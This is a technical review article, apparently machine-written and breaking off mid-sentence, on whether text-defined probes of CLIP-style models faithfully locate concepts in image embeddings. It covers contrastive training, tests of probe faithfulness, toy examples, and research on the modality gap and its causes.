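# Can text-defined probes faithfully locate concepts in image representations and other non-language representations?

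## How a text probe for images is made, and what would make it faithful

A text probe searches an image model's internal representations using words. A user writes a phrase such as "a striped animal", and a text encoder turns it into a vector. A picture scores higher for the concept the more closely the image model's vector for that picture points in the same direction. Text probes need no labelled example pictures, so anyone can make one in seconds. Researchers use them to sort image collections, explain classifiers' decisions, label the internal units of vision systems, and check whether those systems rely on things they should ignore. All of these uses depend on the probe responding to the thing the phrase names. It may instead respond to something that usually appears with that thing, such as grassland in pictures of zebras, and users cannot tell which from the score alone.

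### Embeddings and contrastive training

An embedding is the list of numbers (a vector) by which a model represents an image, a text or a sound. *ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026), for example, uses an encoder that outputs 1,536 numbers per image. Usually no one can interpret any of these numbers alone. The useful information is in how embeddings relate to one another, which is usually measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If each vector is first normalised, meaning divided by its length, the cosine equals the dot product, which is the sum of the products of corresponding entries.

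An image encoder and a text encoder that have nothing to do with each other produce vectors that one cannot compare. Contrastive training gives them a common space. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI used it to build CLIP, the model they introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), and most research on text probes concerns CLIP and its successors. At each training step the computer takes a batch of N images with their captions, encodes all of them, and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. N of the resulting N × N numbers belong to true pairs and the rest to mismatches. Training then adjusts both encoders so that the true pairs score higher and the mismatches lower. In effect each batch sets two rounds of multiple-choice questions, one asking which caption belongs to each image and the other asking which image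 belongs to each caption. Writing $x_i$ and $t_i$ for the normalised embeddings of the i-th image and its caption, and $\tau$ for a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates near misses from matches, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{x_i\cdot t_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{x_j\cdot t_i/\tau}}\right]$$

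The left-hand fraction compares an image with all the captions, and the right-hand one compares a caption with all the images. The loss is symmetric because it weights both equally. SigLIP, a later family of models, learns to judge whether each image-caption pair matches instead of picking the match from a set, but people build text probes for it in the same way.

The loss depends only on how well the encoder distinguishes the right caption from the others in the batch. If grassland appears in nearly every picture of a zebra, grass helps to match the caption "a zebra", and the loss does little to make the encoder separate the two. Zhou and Gerych point out that the standard objectives align images with texts without directly encouraging the model to give different concepts separate directions. A matching image and caption also don't have to be close together in absolute terms, only closer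 than mismatched pairs. Image and text embeddings occupy different regions of the shared space, which is known as the modality gap.

### From a phrase to a probe

The basic method has three steps, which *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) gives as formulas. First, the concept's name goes into a short phrase, such as "a photo of stripes". The text encoder then turns the phrase into a vector, which is normalised. Finally, the dot product of this vector with the normalised embedding of a picture gives the picture's score for stripes.

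*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) describes the same operation as a linear classifier. A linear classifier multiplies an embedding by a set of weights. These are ordinarily learned from labelled pictures, but here the text encoder supplies them. To classify a picture without labelled examples of the categories, CLIP makes one such probe per category and picks the category with the highest score. A probe for a single concept gives only one score per picture, so its user must compare scores across pictures or choose a threshold.

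Three refinements are common:

- Averaging over templates: encode many phrasings ("a photo of a zebra", "a drawing of a zebra") and average the vectors, so that no one wording dominates. CLIP's developers averaged 80.
- Subtracting the mean text embedding: remove from the probe whatever all phrases have in common.
- Taking the difference of two phrases: encode "a striped animal" and "an animal" and subtract, so that what the phrases share cancels.

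In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) subtract a mean from each word's vector because the model's vectors do not centre on zero. Each vector is the sum of a component common to all words and a component particular to the word, and without a correction the common component dominates every cosine similarity. They estimate the common component as the average over 100 varied words, such as "gondola" and "knowledge". Their model is a multimodal language model, which reads image patches and words in one sequence, so they take the probe from the model's internal activity at the word's position and need no separate text encoder.

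Text probes can also work on image models that have no text encoder. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, fit a linear map from the embeddings of an ordinary image classifier to those of CLIP, minimising the squared error over a set of training images. They then average the embeddings of several captions per concept, normalise, subtract the mean from both text and image embeddings, and use the cosine between the two as the concept's strength. A faulty map could make a good probe inaccurate, so they check the maps separately.

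### Concepts as directions

All of this assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) distinguishes several versions of the hypothesis that writers often conflate. Under the weakest version, a flat boundary can separate the embeddings of pictures with the concept from those of pictures without it. Under the hypothesis proper, when two pictures differ in only one concept, such as a clean carpet and the same carpet dirty, the difference between their embeddings points in the same direction for every such pair, though its length may vary. A still stronger version also fixes the length, so that an embedding is a sum of one vector per concept.

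Sonthalia and colleagues tested the middle version on 46 vision encoders and ten families of concepts. Real photographs rarely come in pairs that differ in only one respect, so the researchers matched each picture of a handwritten 2, for example, with the most similar picture of a 3. They then tested whether the differences between matched pairs lined up better than those between random pairs. The differences did so in 99.1% of tests within a single kind of picture, but in only 52.2% when a direction found in one kind was tested on another. The rate across kinds ranged from 99.3% for the change from dog to horse down to 18.3% for dry to wet. A CLIP model passed every comparison across kinds for the change from two to three, using handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. But passing only required beating chance, and the cosines were between 0.51 and 0.74 within one kind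 of picture and between 0.08 and 0.29 across kinds. So a single probe for "three", however it is made, can be at best a compromise among several directions.

Uselis and colleagues also find only partial support for the strongest version. They prove that, under certain conditions on training, a linear readout can reliably recognise unseen combinations of familiar concepts only if each embedding is a sum of per-concept vectors, and changing one concept moves the embedding perpendicular to the change for any other. CLIP, SigLIP and the purely visual DINO models partly fit this description. Such sums account for roughly 0.4 to 0.6 of the variation in the relevant part of their embeddings, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Still, *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found directional structure by comparing CLIP embeddings with randomly rotated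 copies of themselves. Embeddings of photographs favoured particular directions, while those of white noise did not.

A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions, but a model may use it to represent many thousands of concepts. The superposition hypothesis, as *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) states it, is that models use nearly perpendicular directions, of which there are vastly more, and that this works because only a few concepts are active in any one input. With directions that are only nearly perpendicular, even a perfectly aimed probe will pick up a little of many other concepts.

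### Image-trained probes and sparse autoencoders

Text probes are usually compared with concept directions learned from pictures. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced these directions as "concept activation vectors". To make a probe for stripes, researchers collect photographs of striped things and random photographs, record the model's internal activity for each, and train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The probe is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. In some of Kim and colleagues' cases, 30 pictures from an image search were enough. A simpler method subtracts the average embedding of the random photographs from that of the striped ones.

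One weakness of the method, as Kim and colleagues note, is that it returns a vector even for a randomly chosen set of pictures. To guard against meaningless probes, they repeat the training, typically 500 times with new random negatives each time, and discard concepts whose results are inconsistent. Repeating the training does not help when the positive examples consistently contain something besides the concept. When they used a probe for "CEO" to rank pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, plausibly because the chief executives in the example photographs wore suits.

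Sparse autoencoders find directions without anyone naming a concept beforehand. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) explains that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for better units among combinations of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *From What to How* (2025) writes this as $\mathbf{x} = \sum_i a_i \mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \varepsilon$, where the $\mathbf{v}_i$ are the dictionary's directions, each $a_i$ is the amount of $\mathbf{v}_i$ in the embedding, $\mathbf{b}$ is a fixed offset and $\varepsilon$ is the error. Training reduces the error while forcing nearly all the $a_i$ to zero. For CLIP, *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports directions for smiles, textures, colours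 and groups of three. The dictionary has no labels, and it is not a perfect inventory of what the model represents. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) cites projects that examined whether autoencoders merge concepts or miss expected ones. According to *Sparse CLIP* (2026), earlier autoencoders trained on the space that CLIP's images and texts share yielded mostly directions that were active for images only or for texts only. This result counts against the expectation that a phrase and a picture use the same directions.

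### Two senses of "locate"

Locating a concept in an image representation here means finding its direction in embedding space, rather than the more everyday sense of finding where it appears in the picture. CLIP usually outputs one vector for the whole picture, so a probe may detect stripes without indicating where they are. A map of the important pixels also does not show which concept made them important. Kim and colleagues demonstrated this with classifiers trained on photographs that had a caption printed at the bottom. They showed 50 people maps of the pixels that mattered to the classifier and asked how much the photograph and the caption had each counted. The participants answered correctly 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

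Image regions can still provide evidence about whether a probe's direction is right. Many image encoders divide a picture into patches and keep a vector for each, so scoring the patches gives a rough map of where the probe responds. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) compares such maps with hand-drawn outlines of the object. If the score of a probe for "horse" comes mainly from the fence behind the horse, the probe has the wrong direction, even if it sorts the pictures well.

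### Four tests of faithfulness

A probe is faithful if its readings depend on the model's representation of the named concept, not on something that merely accompanies the concept. Four tests bear on this, but they measure different things, so a probe can pass some and fail others.

The presence test measures whether a probe's score rises when the concept is in the picture. The result is reported as accuracy on pictures with and without the concept, or as the AUROC, the chance that a random picture with the concept outscores a random one without it (0.5 is guessing). Nearly every study of probes reports a number of this sort. A probe that fails this test is of little use as a detector, but a probe can pass even when its positive examples lack the concept, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed for 148 concepts in a standard image classifier. For horses, for example, they trained an ordinary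 probe on images and gathered the pictures it wrongly flagged. They then trained a second probe with those horseless pictures as its positive examples. Across the concepts, these deliberately wrong probes detected the real objects with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The two kinds of probe also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62. For comparison, the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet", two objects found in the same room, had a cosine of 0.44.

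The association test therefore checks that the score stays low on pictures that contain things usually seen with the concept but not the concept itself, such as grassland without a zebra or a bridle without a horse. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls a concept vector "entangled" if it also responds to another concept, and warns that a measurement made with it will include the other concept's effect without any sign of it. A related fault, concept leakage, occurs in classifiers that take only concept scores as input, when a score carries information about the answer beyond the concept it is named for.

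Probes that do better on presence can do worse on association. Zhou and Gerych compared their own method with one that computes directions as simple differences between group averages. Their method estimates all concepts jointly, to discount those that occur together, and trains small networks on the output of the unchanged encoder to keep the concepts apart. It cut the typical overlap between directions from 0.171 to 0.057 but was worse at detection, with an AUROC of 0.868 against 0.907. They expected this because a detector benefits from every correlated clue. Selecting probes for accuracy alone therefore tends to favor those that rely on such clues.

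The agreement test compares the text direction with the direction found from images, usually by cosine similarity. It takes little compute, and it addresses a concern specific to text probes, that words and pictures may use different directions for the same concept. However, it is only informative if the image-trained probe is accurate. Zebras often appear on grass in both captions and photographs, so the two probes may agree because they make the same mistake, such as detecting grass instead of zebras. Low agreement is also ambiguous, because either probe may be wrong.

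In the intervention test, researchers change an embedding along the probe's direction and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the concept's name would suggest. They can add the direction to the embedding or remove it, as Canizales and colleagues do. Kim and colleagues instead calculated how much the score for "zebra" would change for a tiny step towards "striped". This test provides evidence that the model uses the concept. The other three tests establish at most that information about the concept is available in the embedding, and a model may carry information that plays no part in its decisions. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on pictures without a certain artefact, the circular frame of a microscope lens, so it could not have learned to rely on it. They then audited the classifier with pictures in which the frame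 often accompanied melanoma. As that correlation grew, a linear probe attributed more importance to the frame, up to 12% of the total for all the concepts and diagnoses they examined, although the true figure was zero.

### A probe in three dimensions

A toy model illustrates the difference between the presence test and the association test. Suppose each of its embeddings has three numbers, the first for stripes, the second for grassland and the third for everything else. The faithful direction for stripes is (1, 0, 0). Suppose also that the training captions mentioned stripes mostly when describing zebras, so the phrase "stripes" yields the tilted probe (0.6, 0.8, 0). All vectors below have length 1, and each score is a dot product.

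| Picture | Embedding | Score from the text probe | Score from the faithful direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra on grassland | (0.67, 0.67, 0.33) | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Striped shirt indoors | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Lion on grassland | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.64 | 0 |
| Empty living room | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The text probe passes the presence test because pictures with stripes score 0.65 on average and pictures without them score 0.32. A test using only pictures of zebras and living rooms would show no errors. But the probe fails the association test because the lion, which has no stripes, scores higher than the striped shirt.

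The agreement test can miss the fault, depending on which pictures the tester uses. Subtracting the living room's embedding from the zebra's gives a direction whose cosine with the text probe is 0.81, which looks like a good match, but whose cosine with the faithful direction is only 0.58. Zhou and Gerych point out this effect, in which concepts that occur together pull directions based on group averages towards each other, even when the underlying directions are perpendicular. If the direction is instead learned from all four pictures, as the average of the two striped ones minus the average of the other two, its cosine with the faithful direction rises to 0.93 and its cosine with the text probe drops to 0.48. An intervention would also go wrong, because adding the text probe to the living room's embedding gives (0.6, 0.8, 1), a room with more grassland in it than stripes.

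## The gap between image vectors and text vectors

In the toy model above, pictures and phrases used the same three coordinates and differed only in content. In CLIP they also differ by type, because the modality gap puts image vectors and text vectors in separate regions. When a text probe scores image vectors, part of every score therefore reflects the distance between the two regions, whatever the picture shows. Whether that part causes errors depends on which scores the user compares.

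### Measuring the gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the phenomenon its name and defined the modality gap as the difference between the average image embedding, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_I$, and the average text embedding, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_T$:

$$\mathbf{g} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_I - \boldsymbol{\mu}_T$$

"Mind the Gap" reports a gap of length 0.82 between CLIP's image and text embeddings for 5,000 captioned photographs from COCO, a standard dataset. Normalised embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart. The paper also reports the same separation in models that pair text with videos, medical images or amino-acid sequences.

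The length of $\mathbf{g}$ is easy to compute but hard to compare between models, as Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Two Effects, One Trigger*. One model may spread its embeddings over the whole sphere while another packs them into a small patch, and a gap of 0.82 is far more serious in the second. The measure also ignores which caption belongs to which image. If the two clouds had the same mean but one were rotated, $\mathbf{g}$ would be zero even though every caption lay far from its own picture. Their alternative, the relative modality gap, is

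$$\mathrm{RMG} = \frac{m}{m+w}$$

where $m$ is the average distance between an image and its own caption, $w$ is the average distance between two items of the same type (two images or two texts), and distance means one minus the cosine, divided by two. The measure is 0 when every caption coincides with its image. It is 0.5 when a caption is as far from its own image as unrelated items of one type are from each other. Real models fall on both sides of that value. Among CLIP models trained on different versions of a web collection called CommonPool, the relative gap on COCO ranged from 0.445 to 0.603, which makes $m$ between 0.8 and 1.5 times $w$.

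A model can have a large gap and still perform well. Schrodi and colleagues tested 98 contrastive models on caption retrieval on COCO (finding the caption that belongs to a photograph) and classification on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. If anything, models with larger gaps did slightly better. But performance correlated more strongly with the size of the model, the embedding and the training set than with the gap, and the researchers suspected that these factors were hiding the gap's effect. Among models trained on the same data, a smaller relative gap went with better performance in seven of ten comparisons. This is weak evidence that a smaller gap helps, because each comparison involved between 7 and 20 models that still differed in size, and only three of the ten correlations were statistically significant, one of them in the opposite direction.

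The same researchers found that most of the numbers in a CLIP embedding have nearly the same average for images as for texts, but a few have very different averages. Plotting just two of those few separates the images from the texts perfectly. When the researchers set the numbers whose averages differed most to zero one after another, renormalising the embeddings each time, the gap gradually closed, but retrieval performance dropped sharply and then only partly recovered.

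Their small numerical example explains the drop. An image has the vector (8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.3), its true caption has (5, 0.13, 0.035, 0.02), and a wrong caption has (5, 1.5, 0.7, 0.45). The image's cosine is 0.995 with the true caption and 0.975 with the wrong one. Deleting the first number and renormalising changes these to 0.822 and 0.917, so the wrong caption becomes the closer match. The first number made up nearly all of each vector's length, so the proportions among the small remaining numbers had little effect on the cosines until it was deleted.

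### What a constant offset does to a text probe

Suppose the image encoder places each picture at $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{u} + \mathbf{g}$, where $\mathbf{u}$ is the point the picture would occupy if images shared the text region, and the offset $\mathbf{g}$ is the same for every picture. A text probe $\mathbf{t}$ then gives the score

$$\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{t} = \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{t} + \mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{t}$$

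The term $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{t}$ depends on the phrase and not on the picture. If a user ranks a collection of pictures by their scores for "stripes", the term adds the same amount to every score, so the ranking does not change, and neither does the AUROC, which depends only on ranking. If the user instead asks which of several concepts best fits one picture, each concept's score shifts by a different amount, and the wrong concept can score highest. A fixed threshold also becomes unreliable, because a score of 0.3 may be high for one phrase and low for another.

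For example, let the first coordinate stand for stripes, the second for grass, and the third for whatever separates images from texts. The probe for "stripes" is (0.6, 0, −0.8), the probe for "grass" is (0, 0.75, −0.66), and the offset is (0, 0, 0.5). The offset therefore lowers every score for stripes by 0.40 and every score for grass by 0.33.

| Picture | Position without the offset | Stripes, without → with offset | Grass, without → with offset |
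|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra on grassland | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.48 → 0.08 | 0.45 → 0.12 |
| Striped shirt indoors | (1, 0, 0) | 0.60 → 0.20 | 0 → −0.33 |
| Lion on grassland | (0, 1, 0) | 0 → −0.40 | 0.75 → 0.42 |

The offset changes the higher-scoring description of the zebra picture from "stripes" to "grass", but it doesn't change the order of the three pictures for either concept. With the offset, a user who applied a threshold of 0.3 throughout would find no stripes in any picture but would still find grass behind the lion.

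The harm comes entirely from the difference between −0.40 and −0.33. If all phrases had the same third coordinate, the offset would lower every score equally and would not change which phrase scores highest. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* that contrastive training leads to this arrangement under certain conditions, with the gap perpendicular to every difference between two texts and every difference between two images. In real models the gap is only roughly perpendicular, so they first removed the part of $\mathbf{g}$ that was not perpendicular to these differences, then shifted the texts towards the images by the remainder. Classification accuracy stayed the same, and the models became less sensitive to noise in the embeddings.

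Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, show what the leftover part does when nobody removes it first. They moved images and texts towards each other by a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap, which gives

$$(\mathbf{x}-\alpha\mathbf{g})\cdot(\mathbf{t}+\alpha\mathbf{g}) = \mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{t} + \alpha\,\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{g} - \alpha\,\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{t} - \alpha^2\lVert\mathbf{g}\rVert^2$$

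For any one picture, only the term $-\alpha\,\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{t}$ differs between categories, so one can calculate in advance which category names will benefit from closing the gap. On ten classification benchmarks, the researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.5, the value at which the two means meet before renormalisation. Categories with a larger calculated benefit tended to receive more predictions (average rank correlation 0.74) and more of the pictures whose predictions the correction changed from right to wrong (0.78). Small corrections improved accuracy, but larger ones reduced it as predictions became concentrated in a few categories.

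Because the texts move too, the equation contains the term $\alpha\,\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{g}$, which varies from picture to picture and so matters even for a single probe. Subtracting a constant vector from the probes can change how pictures rank for a concept, but not how concepts rank for a picture. Subtracting one from the images can only reorder the concepts for a picture. Subtracting the mean text embedding, a common refinement of text probes, therefore changes the ranking of pictures, because it removes the score each picture would get from an average phrase.

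All this assumes that scores are plain dot products and that the offset is constant. In practice, software usually rescales each shifted embedding to length 1. This doesn't change the order of the pictures in the example, because all three shifted pictures have length 1.12. If some pictures had larger components along the gap than others, their lengths would differ. Two pictures with scores of 0.30 and 0.28 and lengths of 1.2 and 1.0 would then have cosines of 0.25 and 0.28, which reverses their order. An offset that varies by picture can also reorder the pictures, because $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{t}$ then differs between them.

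There is also a deeper objection to treating the offset as an error. In the toy example the scores without the offset are correct by construction, but nobody has such scores for CLIP. Training adjusts the whole score, including $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{t}$. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, derive the score that would minimise the contrastive loss, and up to scaling and a constant it is

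$$\log\frac{p(\text{image},\text{text})}{p(\text{image})\,p(\text{text})}$$

or how much more often the text accompanies the image than chance would predict. A model that reached this ideal would already have compensated for its offset, and subtracting the offset would spoil the scores. Consistent with this, they found that separately trained models largely agree on the similarities between images and texts even though the embeddings themselves lie in different places, and that shifting CLIP's embeddings to close the gap considerably lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 categories.

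### One direction and several ways to remove it

In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) examined 23 pairings of a dataset with an encoder from the CLIP or SigLIP family. For each pairing, they pooled the image and text embeddings and found the direction $\mathbf{v}$ along which the pooled embeddings vary most. On held-out data, between 94.4% and 99.9% of the squared length of $\mathbf{g}$ lay along $\mathbf{v}$, so the separation of the means is close to one-dimensional. This fits the finding that a few of the embedding's coordinates drive the gap, since a single direction can combine several coordinates.

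If $b$ is the images' average coordinate along $\mathbf{v}$, subtracting that average from a picture gives

$$(\mathbf{x}-b\,\mathbf{v})\cdot\mathbf{t} = \mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{t} - b\,(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{t})$$

As in the offset derivation, subtracting the offset adds a fixed bias to each class, set by the class name's coordinate along $\mathbf{v}$. Sharma and Saxena applied this correction to three encoders on five classification benchmarks. It changed 27% of the predictions and lowered average accuracy from 60.7% to 58.7%. Predictions went from right to wrong for 7.8% of the images and from wrong to right for 5.8%, and the remaining changes replaced one wrong answer with another. So the offset often determines which concept scores highest.

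Other operations that researchers describe as removing the gap gave different results. The table shows the average changes Sharma and Saxena measured. Retrieval here means finding captions for images or images for captions. Mixed search ranks images and texts together in one list. Its score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right items are nearer the top.

| Operation | Classification accuracy (points) | Retrieval (points) | Mixed search |
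|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average coordinate along the gap direction | −2.1 | −6.9 | +0.132 |
| Delete the gap direction | −2.1 | −7.1 | +0.135 |
| Delete the gap direction and renormalise | −9.1 | −14.3 | +0.122 |
| Subtract the full mean of each modality and renormalise | +2.5 | −1.4 | +0.169 |

Only the last operation, usually called mean-centring, improved classification. It takes the mean image embedding $\boldsymbol{\mu}_I$ from every image and the mean text embedding $\boldsymbol{\mu}_T$ from every text. Before renormalisation the score becomes

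$$(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_I)\cdot(\mathbf{t}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_T) = \mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{t} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_I\cdot\mathbf{t} - \mathbf{x}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}_T + \boldsymbol{\mu}_I\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}_T$$

The term $\boldsymbol{\mu}_I\cdot\mathbf{t}$ is the phrase's score on an average picture, and $\mathbf{x}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}_T$ is the picture's score for an average phrase. A centred score thus measures how much better this phrase fits this picture than one would expect from either alone. This is close to what a probe's user wants to know, which explains why Canizales and colleagues centred both types of embedding before comparing them.

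Mean-centring helps most when images and texts must be interchangeable. Without correction, an image query on a mixed collection returns other images before any relevant text. In Sharma and Saxena's larger test of mixed search, centring raised the ranking measure from 0.0002 to 0.24. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) reports substantial gains from removing the gap in the same task. *TextME* (2026) describes a method that trains a network on centred text embeddings alone and then feeds it centred embeddings of other kinds of data. These results do not require the image and text distributions to coincide. According to *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), matching the means does not merge the distributions, and Sharma and Saxena could still tell the modalities apart after centring in 21 of their 23 cases.

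For ordinary retrieval, shrinking certain directions slightly works better than removing them. In *TowerBridge*, Alomari, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) looked for directions along which images match their most similar wrong captions better than their own. The two leading directions aligned with the mean shared by all embeddings and with the modality gap. Removing them made retrieval worse in every CLIP model tested, while shrinking them by 10% improved retrieval in every model. The gap direction evidently carries some information about content, so a probe that ignores it completely loses part of what the model represents.

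The effect of centring also depends on which pictures are used to compute the mean. If they all show zebras, the mean will reflect their stripes, and subtracting it would remove much of what a probe for stripes should detect. The means should therefore come from varied pictures and phrases. Anyone who needs a threshold should still set it separately for each concept, using labelled pictures.

### Why the gap exists

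Researchers disagree about what causes the gap, and the cause affects how it can be repaired. If the gap is an accident of training, it might be a constant offset that one can subtract. If it exists because images and texts contain different information, subtracting an offset can align the average image and text vectors but won't supply the missing information.

One explanation for the gap is that it exists before training. Liang and colleagues passed the same data through a network with 25 different sets of random starting weights, and the embeddings from each set formed their own narrow cone. In an untrained image network, the average cosine between two images was 0.99. They prove that a random layer with a common type of nonlinearity tends to reduce the angle between its inputs, so a deep network pushes all its embeddings towards one direction, which depends on the random weights. CLIP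 has two encoders, so it starts with two cones.

One experiment tested how much the starting position matters by training two models. The first had an ordinary start, with a gap of 1.19. The second started with its text embeddings rotated onto the image embeddings, which left a gap of 0.04. After training, the gap was 1.30 in the first model and 0.75 in the second. The starting position therefore affects the size of the gap, but training can produce a gap even when there is almost none at the start.

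Chowers and colleagues explain why training can leave an initial gap between image and text vectors open. The loss pulls each caption towards its own image and pushes it away from the other images. If the image and text vectors start as two tight, distant clusters, training first removes the variation within each cluster along the line that joins them. After that, the pulls and pushes along that line cancel, provided that the model's matching probabilities add up to one for every image and for every caption. The clusters then align in all other directions but stay apart along this line. The remaining gap barely affects the loss, which depends only on relative closeness.

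Other researchers blame the contrastive loss, particularly its temperature parameter, $\tau$. CLIP's training brings $\tau$ down to 0.01. Liang and colleagues found that moving CLIP's trained image and text embeddings closer together increased the loss at that value, while at higher temperatures closing the gap reduced it. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, removed the difference between modalities by giving two encoders identical starting weights and showing both of them handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the encoders' outputs drifted 0.75 apart, and a linear classifier could always tell which encoder had produced an embedding. At 0.09, the distance was 0.07 and the classifier did little better than chance.

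They attribute this to how the loss penalizes mistakes. When $\tau$ is small, nearly all the loss comes from images for which some wrong caption scores highest, and each such mistake adds roughly the difference between the wrong caption's cosine and the right one's, divided by $\tau$. If the encoders cannot avoid these mistakes, training can still reduce the loss by bringing all the cosines closer together, which happens when the captions form a tight cluster at some distance from the images.

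Raising the temperature narrows the gap but can greatly reduce accuracy. When Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO at a temperature of 0.7, the gap almost vanished, but accuracy on ImageNet was 15.5%, compared with 51.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. They got better results by swapping images and texts for 1% of each batch, so that the loss also pushed images away from images and texts away from texts. The gap shrank from 0.88 to 0.12, and accuracy rose to 54.0%.

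The third explanation is information imbalance, meaning that an image contains much that its caption leaves out. Schrodi and colleagues argue that the image encoder cannot predict which details a caption will mention, so its embedding can never match the caption's exactly. Once matching pairs are as close as they can get, the loss can fall further only if mismatched pairs move apart. Because the loss never compares two images or two texts, this pushes the image embeddings as a group away from the text embeddings. In their experiments, the gap grew when they removed information from the captions. In models trained on CommonPool, it was smaller whenever the dataset's makers had filtered out poorly matched pairs.

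These explanations conflict less than they seem to. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) argued that the loss alone is responsible, because a gap remained in an idealised experiment that removed the other suspected causes. Schrodi and colleagues repeated the experiment with two identically initialised encoders and identical pictures, and the relative gap after training was only 0.006. When they randomly cropped one of the two pictures half of the time, it was 0.149. Mager and colleagues' pairs were also imperfectly matched, because each encoder received its own randomly rotated, cropped and noisy version of a digit. In Liang and colleagues' simulations, closing the gap raised the loss only when some pairs were mismatched. *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning* (2024) uses a mathematical analysis of training to identify temperature and mismatched pairs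 as influences on the gap.

Most of these results fit an account in which imperfect pairs make some mistakes unavoidable, a low temperature makes separating the clouds an easy way to limit the resulting loss, and the starting weights influence how far apart the clouds end up. The account is still tentative, and *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) objects that researchers have tested most of the proposed causes on only a small number of pairs. If the account is right, ordinary web captions will keep producing a gap, and subtracting a constant will fix only part of the problem.

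### Varying the gap in medical models

The gap causes more trouble with medical images because they resemble one another so closely. Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, measured how closely embeddings cluster by the length of their mean, which approaches 1 when they all point the same way. For CLIP it was 0.97 on chest X-rays and 0.69 on a set of everyday photographs. The square of this length is the average cosine between two image embeddings, about 0.94 for the X-rays and 0.48 for the photographs. The difference between a healthy chest and a diseased one is therefore a small part of the vector, and even a slight difference in offset between two phrases can outweigh it.

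Restrepo and colleagues varied the gap in two general and two medical models by shifting image and text vectors towards each other in ten steps and renormalising them. At each step, they joined each case's image and text vectors and trained a linear classifier on labelled examples for tasks such as detecting fluid around the lungs or diabetic eye disease. They used four medical and four non-medical datasets. Partly closing the gap consistently improved the AUROC. Closing it fully was sometimes slightly worse than stopping earlier, particularly for the medical models on two sets of retinal photographs. The researchers attribute this to a loss of information specific to images or to texts, and recommend tuning the gap for each task.

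These results carry over to text probes only in part. A linear classifier with weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a fitted constant $a$ can absorb any shift $\mathbf{c}$ of its inputs, because $\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{c})+a = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+(a-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c})$. The shift alone cannot change what the classifier can learn, so the improvements must come from the renormalisation or from easier training. A text probe has no fitted constant, so the offset enters its scores directly. The best setting for a trained medical classifier may therefore be a poor one for a text probe on the same images, and labelled cases are needed to decide how far to close the gap.

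## Whether a concept has the same direction in text and in images

Subtracting a constant moves every image vector by the same amount, so it doesn't change how the image vectors lie relative to one another. If adding stripes to an animal moves an image embedding one way and a caption embedding another way, centring cannot bring the two movements into line. With the constant offset removed, one can write an image embedding and its caption's embedding as

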